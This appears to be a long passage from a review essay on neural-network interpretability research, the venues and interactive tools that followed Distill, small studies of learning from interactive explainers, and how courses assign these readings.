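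Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. The follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes more testable claims. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of the neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison, so this figure makes the descriptions look more accurate than they are. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the Qwen model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

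That last result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep when all were allowed the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token grew about twentyfold. Someone following a large model's computation would therefore have far more neurons to read, even if every one were clear.

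Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the J-lens to study what neurons add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" in texts about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix two subjects when judged by the texts that activate it, but it adds the same name in both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

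None of this makes the pentagon wrong, because superposition involves more than mixed neurons, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If a model uses more features than its residual stream has dimensions, the features have to overlap there, even if each neuron responds to only one feature. The open question is whether researchers need to train a second network before they can study the first. Teachers who use the cat-and-car neuron should now present it as a disputed example.

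### How the thread differs from a journal

Readers of Distill's articles on InceptionV1 could run the same network themselves. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders can repeat the methods on open models but can't check the claims about Claude directly. The thread is also mostly Anthropic's work, though *Toy Models of Superposition* lists a Harvard affiliation, and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote Distill's t-SNE article, is one of its co-authors.

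Review varies from post to post. Anthropic asks readers to treat the monthly updates like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, and it made much the same request in *Transformer Circuit Videos* in 2021. Some updates name an editor, who is from the same team. Nick Turner edited Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a month after he had co-written the note on "green" features that Harish Kamath edited. Informal review suits this material, because a journal might never have published a result as small as Der, Kamath and Thompson's. They report a method for summarising a whole turn of conversation with fewer features, and include a test on which it did worse than the standard method (74% against 95%).

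The larger papers sometimes get more scrutiny. *Toy Models of Superposition* includes invited comments from outside researchers, following Distill's example, and several replications. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the experts invited to comment on the workspace paper. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of exchange with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They put later findings in italics, so readers can see what changed after their first draft. This is close to what a good referee does, and more visible. But Anthropic chose them, and they had helped develop the theory that inspired the paper, so they weren't disinterested.

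The thread's purpose is also changing. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had moved from trying to fully understand networks towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Readers may see more articles about monitoring and investigating particular models, and fewer like the one on five features in a plane.

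For a beginner, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is the easiest start because it presents the workspace research in plain language. The opening of *Toy Models of Superposition* requires only dot products and some patience. Anyone who has worked through its pentagon example can follow the main idea of *Towards Monosemanticity*, especially after browsing the features in that paper. *Towards Monosemanticity* is still difficult, though. The blogger who explained it on Astral Codex Ten wrote, after consulting people he considered much smarter, that he "might, just barely, sort of understand this". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* works well one case at a time, provided the reader knows that the cases are selected.

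*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* makes sense only to readers who have read the induction example in the first paper. *Circuit Tracing*, nearly all the monthly updates, and the methods section of the workspace paper are written for readers who already work in the field. The updates pose an added risk because they are on the same site as the finished papers, and a search can lead newcomers directly to an update.

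## Venues and tools that took over from Distill

Distill gave its authors a neutral place to publish, found reviewers, helped with editing and supplied a page template that could hold interactive figures. Since 2021 other people have picked up most of these jobs separately, but no organisation has taken over the editing.

### A template without a journal

The template was the easiest part of Distill to keep using, because the editors had made it open source. They pointed authors to David Ha, who had used it with Jürgen Schmidhuber for *World Models* (2018), in which an agent learns to play games inside its own simulation of them. Readers can also play in the simulation. Ha put the article on its own small website, hosted by GitHub.

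Distill's editors liked standalone sites because Distill articles often had authors from several organisations, and an article on one organisation's blog looks like that organisation's work. But nobody outside the team has to read an article before it goes up on a standalone site, and no front page leads readers to it.

The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's own site for its interpretability research, is still publishing in 2026. It has regular readers and paid staff, but it is not a neutral venue. The organisers of a blog post track at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, complain that companies such as Google and OpenAI can assign whole teams of designers and writers to a blog, while few individual researchers manage to keep one going.

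### Two venues with reviewers

Distill's hiatus notice named one other place to send interactive work, the workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability (VISxAI). It is still running, and IEEE VIS, a visualization research conference, lists the ninth edition among its 2026 workshops.

VISxAI's organisers ask for "explainables", which can take any format as long as the story is visual and interactive (*7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability*, 2024). Authors may attach an ordinary paper, but reviewers judge the explainable and may ignore the paper. The workshop gives awards every year, which Distill never managed to do with its prize. One of the workshop's first explainables, *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* (2018), later became a Distill article.

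VISxAI is small, though, with twelve short talks in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 talks included Transformer Explainer and two on in-context learning. The 2025 schedule also left only about three weeks for revision, which is enough to fix a confusing caption but probably not to rethink a diagram. According to VISxAI's *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2025), submissions closed on 6 August, decisions went out on 8 September and final versions were due on 1 October.

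The ICLR track is larger. ICLR started it in 2022 because up-to-date teaching material was scarce, and accepted 20 of more than 60 submissions that year. It published 22 posts in 2024. ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts* reports that 48 of 96 submissions were accepted in 2025 (the conference's fact sheet lists 49 posters), and ICLR (2026) lists 56 posts for the fifth edition.

ICLR's *A more open process* describes how a post gets reviewed:

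1. The author writes the post in the track's template, removes all names and sends the files to the track's GitHub repository.
2. A program builds the post and puts it on a public web address.
3. Reviewers read the live page and write their reviews on OpenReview, a site that many machine learning conferences use. The organisers ask them not to look through the repository's history, which might reveal the author.

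ICLR's reviewers assess posts for qualities that include "clarity and pedagogy". In the 2025 edition, according to ICLR's *Reviewing Process*, reviewers had to say whether a post added something significant to the papers it cited, and whether accurate and clear arguments supported the addition. Authors must declare any connection to the papers they discuss, such as a shared employer or a collaboration in the past three years, and reviewers then check whether the post is too favorable to those papers. Authors waited eleven weeks for a decision in the 2026 edition.

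Authors also can't use a post to advertise their own past publications. This rule prevents the kind of suspicion that Distill's editors attracted with their own articles. It also makes it hard for researchers to explain their own discoveries there, although they often understand them best.

The track suits critical work well. In one of the 2026 posts, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Andy Arditi re-examines a 2025 finding that when a language model reads a random walk through a graph whose points are words, its vectors for those words come to be arranged like the graph. This suggested that the model first rebuilds the graph and then uses it to predict the next word. Arditi argues that induction heads are enough to make these predictions. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be a neighbour of "apple", so a head that repeats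 whatever followed the word last time always predicts a valid next step.

He explains the arrangement of the vectors as a by-product of the previous-token heads that feed induction heads. These heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour in the graph. For example, suppose three words are linked in a row, A–B–C, and their vectors start out perpendicular, so every pair has a cosine of 0. In a random walk, A and C always follow B, while B follows A half the time and C half the time. Adding the average predecessor turns the vectors into A + B, C + B and B + ½A + ½C. The cosine is now 0.87 between neighbours and 0.5 between A and C. The vectors reflect the graph, although no part of the calculation used it to predict anything. Arditi also switched off the induction heads, which hurt the model's predictions far more than switching off random heads did.

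This resembles Distill's 2019 discussion of adversarial examples, but without printed replies from the original researchers. The track offers less to readers who want live diagrams. Its posts use a page layout named "distill", and authors have a folder for interactive figures. But ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* says the organisers want to avoid "heavily engineered" posts, giving Distill's standard of 100 or more hours of work as the example, and prefer clear writing to dynamic visualizations. An ICLR post can therefore look like a Distill article but lack the interactive work that took Distill's authors the most time.

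### Tools that open the model itself

Some of the best live figures now come as tools with little or no article around them. Brendan Bycroft's *LLM Visualization* is a three-dimensional drawing of a transformer that the reader can rotate and zoom into. The model is real but tiny, with about 85,000 parameters, and it only sorts six letters, each an A, B or C. A written guide explains the computation from the embedding to the final softmax while the view moves to the matching part. The drawing also shows the shapes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for scale. It shows clearly where every number goes but not what any number means, and a model that sorts letters has few concepts to find.

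Neuronpedia is a free website for looking up the features of open models. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, has posts through October 2026. The team made the code open source in March 2025 and published its first collaboration with Anthropic that June. In June 2026 it added HeadVis, with more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models, so readers of Anthropic's article about heads in Claude can look for similar ones in open models.

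Its circuit tracer draws attribution graphs like the ones Anthropic made for Claude. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a version by the research group OpenMOSS that also breaks attention into features. It works on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. A session with the Dallas prompt from the last section could go like this:

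1. The reader picks the model and opens the ready-made Dallas graph, or types a new prompt and generates a graph for it. The prompt's tokens run along the bottom and the predicted token is at the top.
2. Circles stand for features from the MLP layers and triangles for attention features. The reader clicks on a circle above "Dallas", and a dashboard shows the texts that activate this feature most. If most of them are about Texas, "Texas" is a reasonable first label.
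3. The reader clicks on a triangle above the last token. Hovering over a word in its dashboard shows which earlier words the feature drew on there.
4. A connections panel lists what made the feature attend to "Dallas" in this prompt. Some entries are single features and some are pairs, with one feature at the attending position and one at "Dallas".
5. The reader predicts which circles will disappear if "Dallas" becomes "Oakland", generates the second graph and compares. If the "Texas" circle is still there, the label was wrong.

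The pairs in step 4 need a short example. Suppose the last token has the features "capital" and "is", and "Dallas" has the features "Texas" and "city". The attention score is a sum over the four possible pairs:

| | Texas | city | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| is | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

The single-feature totals show that "capital" and "Texas" are important, and the pair entry shows that they mostly work together. From the totals alone, a reader couldn't rule out that each one attracts attention regardless of the other.

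*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents attribution graphs that have already been interpreted, so readers learn the results faster and with much less effort than if they analyzed the graphs themselves. Someone who does that analysis with an interactive tool learns how many nodes have no obvious meaning and how much judgement goes into a tidy diagram.

The tool also has no author to point out wrong labels. Neuronpedia gets many of its labels from a language model, and Lin and colleagues report that their usual method produced useless ones, such as "snippets of code" for a model trained only on Python. They had to write a new labelling method to get "for loop and its iterable". A session with Qwen also can't confirm or refute the article's findings about Claude. A newcomer should probably read the Dallas case before opening the graph, because starting with the graph puts them in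 the kind of unguided sandbox that Victor objected to.

### Can AI supply the missing hours?

The growth of the ICLR track seems relevant to the Distill editors' view that authors lacked time and rare skills more than a venue. The number of posts more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while submissions to the whole conference rose by 60%, based on the totals in ICLR (2025). But the track both reduced the work required of authors and offered them credit through peer review and a poster at a major conference, so its growth can't show which of the two attracted them.

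A better test may come from language models that write the code for interactive figures. Lin and colleagues say that an interpretability tool now often costs "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", and that finding the good ones is the harder problem. So they started Interpretability Explorer, a map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to. They build such tools for a living, so their impression may not hold for a researcher who has never made one.

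Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating ViviDoc*, built a system that turns a topic into an interactive document. One AI agent plans the document, a second writes the text and code, and a third checks the result. Between the first two steps, a person can edit the plan, which describes each figure in four parts. For a figure about π, they are:

- *State:* the radius r, on a slider from 0.5 to 5, and three values computed from it, the circumference 2πr, the diameter 2r and their ratio.
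- *Render:* a circle of the right size, with the three values as labels.
- *Transition:* dragging the slider changes r, and the rest updates.
- *Constraint:* the ratio stays at about 3.14159, which is the lesson the reader should take away.

Three experts rated 20 documents on ten topics without knowing how each had been made. Half came from ViviDoc and half from a single request to Gemini 3.0 Flash, the model ViviDoc used. On a scale of 1 to 5, ViviDoc's documents scored higher than the single-request ones for content (4.17 to 2.07), interaction (4.00 to 2.40) and visual quality (3.73 to 2.37).

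These differences are large, but a single request is a weak baseline. Tang and colleagues also switched off the human editing for this comparison, so the scores measure the value of a plan, not of the collaboration in the paper's subtitle. Three other people tried the editing and found it easy (5 out of 5), but all three had experience in making interactive content or designing educational tools, so they don't represent people who lack these skills.

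The π example also shows what can go wrong. The program computes the circumference from π, so the ratio comes out as π whatever the reader does. If the code had used 3 by mistake, the slider would show just as convincingly that the ratio is always 3. A figure that measured the circle, for example by adding up the sides of a polygon inside it, would let the reader discover the ratio. Noticing this difference requires thinking about what the figure proves, which is part of the skill the Distill editors found rare.

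Wang, Wang and Wen (2026), in *Evaluating Interactivity*, tried to automate the judging. They collected 2,497 AI-made explorable explanations of 127 computer science concepts from six models, none of them a leading model by then. Their program, EE-Eval, has a language model describe each page as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. An animation of a sorting algorithm might have the states "ready", "running", "paused" and "finished". It then compares this with an ideal version for the same concept, which experts and a language model had prepared:

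score = 0.4 × structure + 0.4 × meaning + 0.2 × exact match

The structure score includes the number of states, so a page with four states gets 0.8 on that part if the ideal has five. The meaning score compares the wording of the states and actions, and exact match is either 1 or 0.

Human raters scored 166 of the pages, two people to a page. On the sample with the natural mix of pages, EE-Eval's scores correlated at 0.73 with human ratings of interactivity, compared with 0.53 for a model that saw only screenshots. Automatic tests that clicked through the page correlated at −0.60, perhaps because ambitious pages broke the tests more often. Wang and colleagues then built a harder sample, with pages that looked better than they worked or ran smoothly but taught little. EE-Eval's correlation fell to 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance at that sample size. The harder sample is more relevant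 to teaching, since beginners are the most likely to mistake a polished page for a good one.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that EE-Eval doesn't check whether the content is correct or whether anyone learns from it. For example, an animation that sorted numbers into the wrong order would have the same four states as a correct one.

Neither project tests the editors' view. Both are based on the assumption that interactive articles take a lot of work to make, and ViviDoc is evidence that the coding, at least, now takes less work. To test the rest, someone would have to give such a system to researchers who know their subject but can't build web pages, record how many hours they spend, and compare what learners get from the resulting articles with what they get from articles made by hand.

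### The job nobody took

An author who wants months of help from an experienced editor currently has nowhere to apply. Distill's editors could not sustain that help even for a handful of articles a year, and neither VISxAI nor ICLR offers it. The help matters more now that an author can program a plausible figure and publish it the same afternoon, because the weeks that programming used to take gave authors time to notice when a figure proved nothing.

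The most promising substitute checks research claims rather than explanations. Lin and colleagues describe a project by Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability himself, that lets an AI coding agent repeat a published experiment on open models and submit the results for others to inspect. His first attempt was a draft replication of Anthropic's recent paper about emotion concepts on six small open models. Distill's reviewers also asked how well an article communicated, which a replication doesn't test, since an experiment can replicate even if its best-known diagram misleads students.

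## What studies show about learning from interactive articles

Distill's reviewers read each article and judged how well it communicated. Researchers can test this directly by giving the material to people who don't know the subject and comparing their answers with those of people who learned from something else. Few researchers have done this for neural networks, and the studies are small.

### Five claimed benefits

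*Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020), published in Distill, makes the fullest case for the medium. It surveys about sixty interactive articles and describes five benefits, each supported by research on education, journalism or visualization.

| Benefit | Typical technique | Research behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting people and data | Animation and attractive design | People spend longer on content they find attractive, and both time and emotion predict learning |
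| Making systems playful | Simulations with adjustable settings | Classroom games motivate students without harming what they learn, and sometimes improve it |
| Prompting self-reflection | Asking the reader to guess a trend, or answer a quiz, before showing the answer | Explaining material to oneself and answering questions about it both improve recall |
| Personalizing reading | Using the reader's home town, or letting the reader set the pace | Personal content can increase engagement and learning, and people learn better from short segments |
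| Reducing cognitive load | Showing details only on request | People can take in only so much at once |

Most of this support is indirect. The first row, for example, combines a finding about attractiveness and time with another about time and learning, and neither shows that a particular animated article teaches more than a plain one. Conlen also notes in his dissertation that many studies may have favoured animation because the animated version contained more information than the static one.

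The third row has the most direct evidence. In experiments that the survey cites, people who drew their guess of a trend on a chart before seeing the data remembered the data better. Also showing them other people's guesses did not clearly help. The figures in Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread mostly rely on sliders, hovering and clicking, and rarely ask for a guess first. The t-SNE article could easily ask readers how many clusters they expect before they run the algorithm on random points at perplexity 2.

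Fred Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for interactive articles is limited. Large publishers don't share their usage figures, and laboratory results may not apply to ordinary reading. In one of the few public statements, The New York Times reported that only a fraction of its readers used the interactive parts and suggested that designers move away from them. Hohman was more confident when he told the journalism site Storybench that the techniques "show a moderate boost in information retention". He and Matthew Conlen edited an interactive magazine, and Conlen built software for writing such articles, so they had reasons to hope the medium works.

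### A tool against a text

Bäuerle, Albus and colleagues (2020) ran what they describe as the first quantitative test of an interactive tool for teaching neural networks. Their tool, exploRNN, teaches the LSTM, which Olah had explained with static drawings. A small network trains in the browser to continue a wave or a short text, and the user can add layers, change the learning rate and pause after each round of training. Clicking on a layer opens a single LSTM cell, where an animation shows data moving through the gates one step at a time.

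The participants were 37 students from a deep learning course at Ulm University who already knew simpler networks. Bäuerle and colleagues assigned them at random, 19 to the tool and 18 to a text with figures and formulas that contained the same information. Both groups decided for themselves when to stop, and averaged a little over 40 minutes. They then answered 11 open questions of three kinds:

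- *Recall:* for example, naming the training algorithm for recurrent networks.
- *Comprehension:* for example, explaining what a formula for the cell state means.
- *Transfer:* for example, working out how to judge whether a network that continues poems has made a correct prediction.

| | Text | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 63% |
| Comprehension | 65% | 66% |
| Transfer | 58% | 68% |
| All 11 questions | 68% | 65% |
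| Perceived difficulty of the subject (share of the maximum rating) | 62% | 49% |
| Perceived effort caused by the presentation (share of the maximum rating) | 48% | 37% |
| Liking, out of 5 | 3.27 | 4.35 |

The students found the tool easier and liked it more, but they learned no more from it overall and remembered fewer terms. One student explained that the name of the algorithm hadn't mattered while using the tool. Another reason Bäuerle and colleagues suggest is that the tool has no obvious end, as a text does, so someone who has run a few successful experiments may feel finished too early.

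The recall result is weaker than the paper makes it look. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two materials were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The paper reports p = 0.028 for recall, which matches a one-tailed test, one that counts differences in a single direction. Such a test makes sense only if the researchers predicted that direction, and they had predicted that the tool would do better. A two-tailed test gives about 0.056, just above the threshold. The p-value for perceived difficulty also rises above it, to about 0.058, while the one for effort stays below it, at about 0.046.

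The 10-point lead on transfer is the most interesting result for anyone who hopes that interactive material deepens understanding, but it was not statistically significant, and an error in the results table makes it hard to assess. The paper lists a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores spread around the average) of 69.5 points for the text group's transfer scores. For 18 people with an average of 58 on a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible value is about 51. According to the reported test, the lead was smaller than its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between groups like these. The tool could therefore have improved transfer a lot, had no effect, or made it worse.

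### A tool against a blog post and a video

Cho and colleagues tested Transformer Explainer against two popular alternatives, Alammar's blog post on GPT-2 and a video series by 3Blue1Brown on YouTube. Transformer Explainer draws the whole model as bands that flow from the input tokens on the left to the next token on the right. Clicking on a component expands it to show its calculations while the overview stays visible. A card in the corner leads the user through 20 short explanations and highlights the part of the drawing that each one describes.

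The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and rated their own knowledge of generative AI as low. They could study for up to 45 minutes, and then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz without access to the material. One question asked why a model uses several attention heads, and another how temperature affects the text. The researchers removed parts of the blog post and videos unrelated to these topics.

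The tool group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about 5.1 out of 7, which was significantly better than the blog and video groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). These tests were also one-tailed, but this time in the predicted direction, and doubling the p-values gives 0.042, which is still below 0.05. The evidence that participants rated the experience with the tool higher is weaker, because doubling those p-values gives 0.052 against the blog and 0.066 against the video.

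The results by topic give some support to the idea that interaction caused the advantage. The tool group did significantly better than the blog group on output probabilities, where the tool has sliders, and significantly better than the video group on the overall architecture, which the tool shows with flowing bands. The tool group did comparatively poorly on MLP layers, the only topic without interactive elements of its own. But the tool, the blog post and the video also differ in wording, length and order, so the study can't isolate the effect of interaction. The exploRNN comparison was stricter in this respect, because both groups got the same information.

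The exclusions are a second concern. Cho and colleagues removed 38 of the 128 people who started, for spending five minutes or less on their material, failing simple questions about it or rushing the quiz. These checks make sense, but each material had its own questions. If one set was harder, or one material lost more of its weaker learners, the remaining groups of 30 would no longer be comparable.

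CNN Explainer and Diffusion Explainer come from overlapping teams. CNN Explainer lets learners follow a convolutional network's filters as they slide over an image, and Diffusion Explainer animates the steps by which an image generator produces a picture while the user changes its settings. Cho and colleagues cite CNN Explainer, TensorFlow Playground and GAN Lab, a similar tool for another kind of image generator, as work that demonstrated the benefits of interactive explanations. This is generous to TensorFlow Playground and GAN Lab, because Bäuerle and colleagues had pointed out that nobody had evaluated them systematically and quantitatively.

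### What groups of this size can detect

A study that finds no difference between two materials may have been too small to detect one. If each group has n people, the standard error of the measured difference is √(2/n) standard deviations of the scores. For an 80% chance of a significant two-tailed result, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error. With 30 people per group, that is 2.8 × √(2/30) = 0.72 standard deviations.

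| People per group | Smallest true difference with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or 19 (exploRNN) | 0.9 standard deviations | About 1 in 3 |
| 30 (Transformer Explainer) | 0.7 | About 1 in 2 |
| 63 | 0.5 | 4 in 5 |
| 175 | 0.3 | Nearly certain |

Researchers in education and psychology commonly call a difference of 0.5 standard deviations moderate. If interactive tools gave the moderate boost that Hohman described, a study the size of exploRNN's would miss it about two times in three.

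Across all 11 exploRNN questions, the text group scored 3 points higher than the tool group, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from the text being 15 points better to the tool being 9 points better. The difference was not significant, but this interval is too wide to show that the two materials teach equally well. The width of the interval should also be checked for the null result of Lo, Cao and colleagues on misleading charts before anyone treats it as proof that interaction is useless.

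Small groups also tend to exaggerate positive results. With 30 people in each group, a measured difference has to be about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If a tool's true advantage were 0.3 standard deviations, the difference would reach significance only about one time in five, and the measured advantage would then be well above the true one. The Transformer Explainer result is good evidence that the tool beat these two alternatives on this quiz, but a larger study would probably find a smaller gap.

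### Feeling that one has learned

Learners' ratings don't always match their quiz scores. In the study by Cho and colleagues, people who watched the video rated their own understanding about as high as people who used the tool, but scored significantly lower on the quiz. One viewer who had given a rating of 4 out of 5 wrote, "When I got to the quiz, I didn't really remember the details." Students in the exploRNN study liked the tool much more than the text but scored no better.

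This affects how to interpret praise for interactive articles. Cho and colleagues first compared an earlier version of their tool with a blog post in a test with 145 people, and 74% preferred the tool. This shows a clear preference but gives teachers little evidence of what students will know afterwards. Enjoyment may still help indirectly if it gets people to start or spend more time. Neither study tested this, because people who agree to take part in an experiment will study the material anyway.

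In the same early test, participants complained that the tool was hard to get started with. In response, the team added the step-by-step card, which participants in the final study rated the most useful feature, ahead of the animated flow and the option to type their own text. This result is consistent with Bret Victor's view that readers need an author to guide them. It also makes it less clear that people learned because of the interactivity, since the feature they rated highest was a sequence of short texts.

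Both studies questioned people straight after they had used the material, and what they knew then may be quite different from what they know a month later. Cho and colleagues say that their study doesn't cover long-term retention or the ability to apply the knowledge elsewhere. They also left the detailed mathematics out of the quiz to suit beginners. Someone could therefore get all seven questions right and be unable to calculate an attention weight, which is the first thing a reader of the Transformer Circuits papers has to do.

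### What readers do on the page

Unlike laboratory participants, who get paid to keep reading, web readers can leave at any moment. In 2019 Conlen, Alex Kale and Jeffrey Heer published records of more than 50,000 visits to three interactive articles. Their software logged how far each visitor scrolled and every change the visitor made to a figure.

*Beat Basics*, an article about musical rhythm, had 10,000 visits. Among desktop visitors, 85% used the interactive parts, with a median of 16 interactions each. This looks very different from the statement by The New York Times, but most of the interactions started when the mouse pointer moved over a graphic, so some were probably accidental. The article also depends on readers playing the rhythms. Half of the desktop visitors left within 86 seconds, long enough to read perhaps 350 words. On phones, where the articles switched off many interactive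 features, the median visit lasted 20 seconds.

The second article is closer to Distill's subjects. *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* introduces t-SNE and similar methods with pictures of artworks. One of its sliders starts at the far right. Many readers never touched it, and others dragged it all the way to the left. Both groups would have missed a lesson that appeared only at a middle setting. Authors can reduce this risk by starting the slider at an instructive value and telling the reader what to try next. The third article, on tuning a guitar, mostly drew people who scrolled through quickly and left.

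Logs like these cover many real readers, but they don't measure learning. A reader who moves a slider 16 times may be exploring a question or just fidgeting, and a reader may have understood the paragraph above the slider without ever touching it.

### Figures for showing and figures for thinking

Andy Matuschak, who wrote the online textbook *Quantum Country* with Michael Nielsen, objects that authors build most interactive figures to show an idea rather than to help readers think. The author already knows the conclusion and designs the controls to lead the reader to it, after which the figure has nothing more to offer. Someone working on an unsolved problem would return the next day to a figure made for thinking.

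The exploRNN tool fits his description. Its makers deliberately kept users from changing the inside of the LSTM cell, and at least one student wished they could. Goh's step-size slider in the article on momentum also shows a result that Goh had already worked out, and nobody would use it to tune a large network. Transformer Explainer is harder to classify, because people can type in sentences that its makers never considered and inspect the model's attention to them. But they can't intervene on a head to find out whether it matters, so they can't answer most of the questions a researcher would ask next.

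The objection is much less convincing for the interpretability articles that report new research. Carter and colleagues noticed the baseball pattern in their own activation atlas and used it to predict which patches would make the network classify an image as a shark. Cho and colleagues list other visual tools that researchers use, including AttentionViz, which shows patterns of attention across all of a model's heads, the logit lens, which shows how a model's prediction of the next token changes from layer to layer, and Circuit Tracer, which draws attribution graphs. Matuschak may well be right about most interactive figures, since explainers are common and research interfaces are rare, but he would be wrong about some of the figures that newcomers to interpretability meet first.

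Figures that are good for thinking tend to be bad for beginners, however, because they usually require expert knowledge. Bäuerle and colleagues left out the numbers inside a memory cell because a beginner would see only meaningless matrices. Figures for thinking and figures for showing may therefore suit different stages of learning. The studies of exploRNN and Transformer Explainer tested figures for showing, using questions whose answers the teachers already knew, so they did not measure what a student gains from working with a research interface.

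### The test that is missing

None of these studies tested an article from Distill or the Transformer Circuits Thread, and no one appears to have published an experiment comparing what people learn from such an article with what others learn from different material. The experiments on feature visualization by Borowski, Zimmermann and others come closest, but they tested whether the pictures help people predict a network's behaviour, not whether reading the article does. The results for exploRNN and Transformer Explainer don't transfer easily to Distill articles, because both are tools with short explanations, while the articles are long arguments with figures. Distill's readers also tend to know more than the people Cho and colleagues recruited.

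The t-SNE article would be a convenient place to start because it already contains still plots that could replace the interactive ones. One group would read it as published. A second would read the same text with still plots at several perplexities, and a third would use the interactive figures but predict each result before running the algorithm. All three groups would then say which clusters they trust in t-SNE plots of unfamiliar data, and answer similar questions a month later.

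To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two of these groups, the researchers would need about 175 people in each, or 525 in total, and more to allow for people who don't return. At the $12 per session that Cho and colleagues paid, paying 525 participants for both rounds would cost about $12,600.

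## How fellowships and university courses assign these articles

Teachers can't wait for that experiment, so they choose articles by judgement. Many publish their reading lists, and comparing old versions with new ones shows which articles they have dropped.

### Zoom In outlasted the other Distill articles

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses on AI safety. According to its *Unit 6*, students in 2023 had two hours for five required texts on interpretability, including *Zoom In* and *Toy Models of Superposition*. *Toy Models* is too long for that slot and appears again among the optional texts, so students probably had to read only an extract. The optional texts also included *Feature Visualization*, the whole Circuits thread and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

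A later version, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* on "Mechanistic interpretability", dates from 2024 or after. It still requires *Zoom In* but makes *Toy Models* optional and drops the three other articles. To introduce superposition, BlueDot assigns Astral Codex Ten's explanation for lay readers.

Will Fithian's graduate reading group at UC Berkeley also assigns *Zoom In*, as the only text of its third week. Fithian (2026), in *AI Interpretability*, calls it the "canonical introduction". Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2025) use the article's car detector to explain circuits.

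Neel Nanda, who mentors newcomers through the research fellowship MATS, gives reasons for such choices in his reading lists. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* (October 2022), he put *Zoom In* in his top priority group because it was short and "conceptual (rather than technical)". He thought its lasting value was a way of thinking about networks in general, with the image circuits as concrete examples. Fithian seems to use it the same way, since he assigns it in the part of his course on what interpretability is for, before the part on methods.

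Nanda also recommended Distill's other vision articles in 2022, with less urgency. He called the curve detector articles a "gold standard", but warned that many of their techniques would not generalise. He wrote that *Feature Visualization* "doesn't really transfer to LLMs" (large language models). In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda (2024) dropped all of these articles, including *Zoom In*, and left only Distill's article on CLIP's neurons, in a bonus section. He explained that he was "massively biased towards recent work that is more relevant to the cutting edge".

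### The framework paper moved to the background

The first Transformer Circuits paper took over as the opening text on Nanda's 2024 list, but university teachers have been less consistent. David Bau's teaching shows the change over six years. In January 2020 he helped teach MIT's *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks* (2020), which offered Olah's work on feature visualization as optional reading. In October 2024, Loftus and colleagues taught a class from his lab at Northeastern University with the framework paper as one of three main texts, and mentioned the Circuits thread only as its predecessor. Northeastern University's course schedule (2026) names no Distill article, and its *Week 1* lists the framework paper as supplementary reading with the comment "Dense but foundational." The three courses had different students and aims, so fashion in the field explains only part of the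 change.

Newer Transformer Circuits papers have also replaced older ones. Fithian skips the framework paper and assigns *Towards Monosemanticity* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. MAIA, a student group at MIT, runs a fellowship whose *Week 6* covers Anthropic's attribution graphs and lists *Toy Models* under further reading. Nanda moved *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* from his second priority group in 2022 to the bonus section in 2024 because he thought nothing important had properly built on it. Robert Minneker (2026), however, still bases a lecture on the older papers and expects students to trace a computation through transformers with zero, one and two layers, the sequence in the framework paper.

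ARENA, a training programme for research engineers, relies on coding exercises, and *New ARENA material* (2026) announced a set on attribution graphs.

The table lists the main Distill and Transformer Circuits articles in each programme or list.

| Programme or list | Year | Required, or high priority | Optional, background or lower priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 2020 | None | *Feature Visualization* |
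| Nanda, first list | 2022 | *Zoom In*, framework paper, *Toy Models* | Induction heads paper, curve articles, *Feature Visualization*, *Building Blocks*, CLIP neurons, rest of the Circuits thread |
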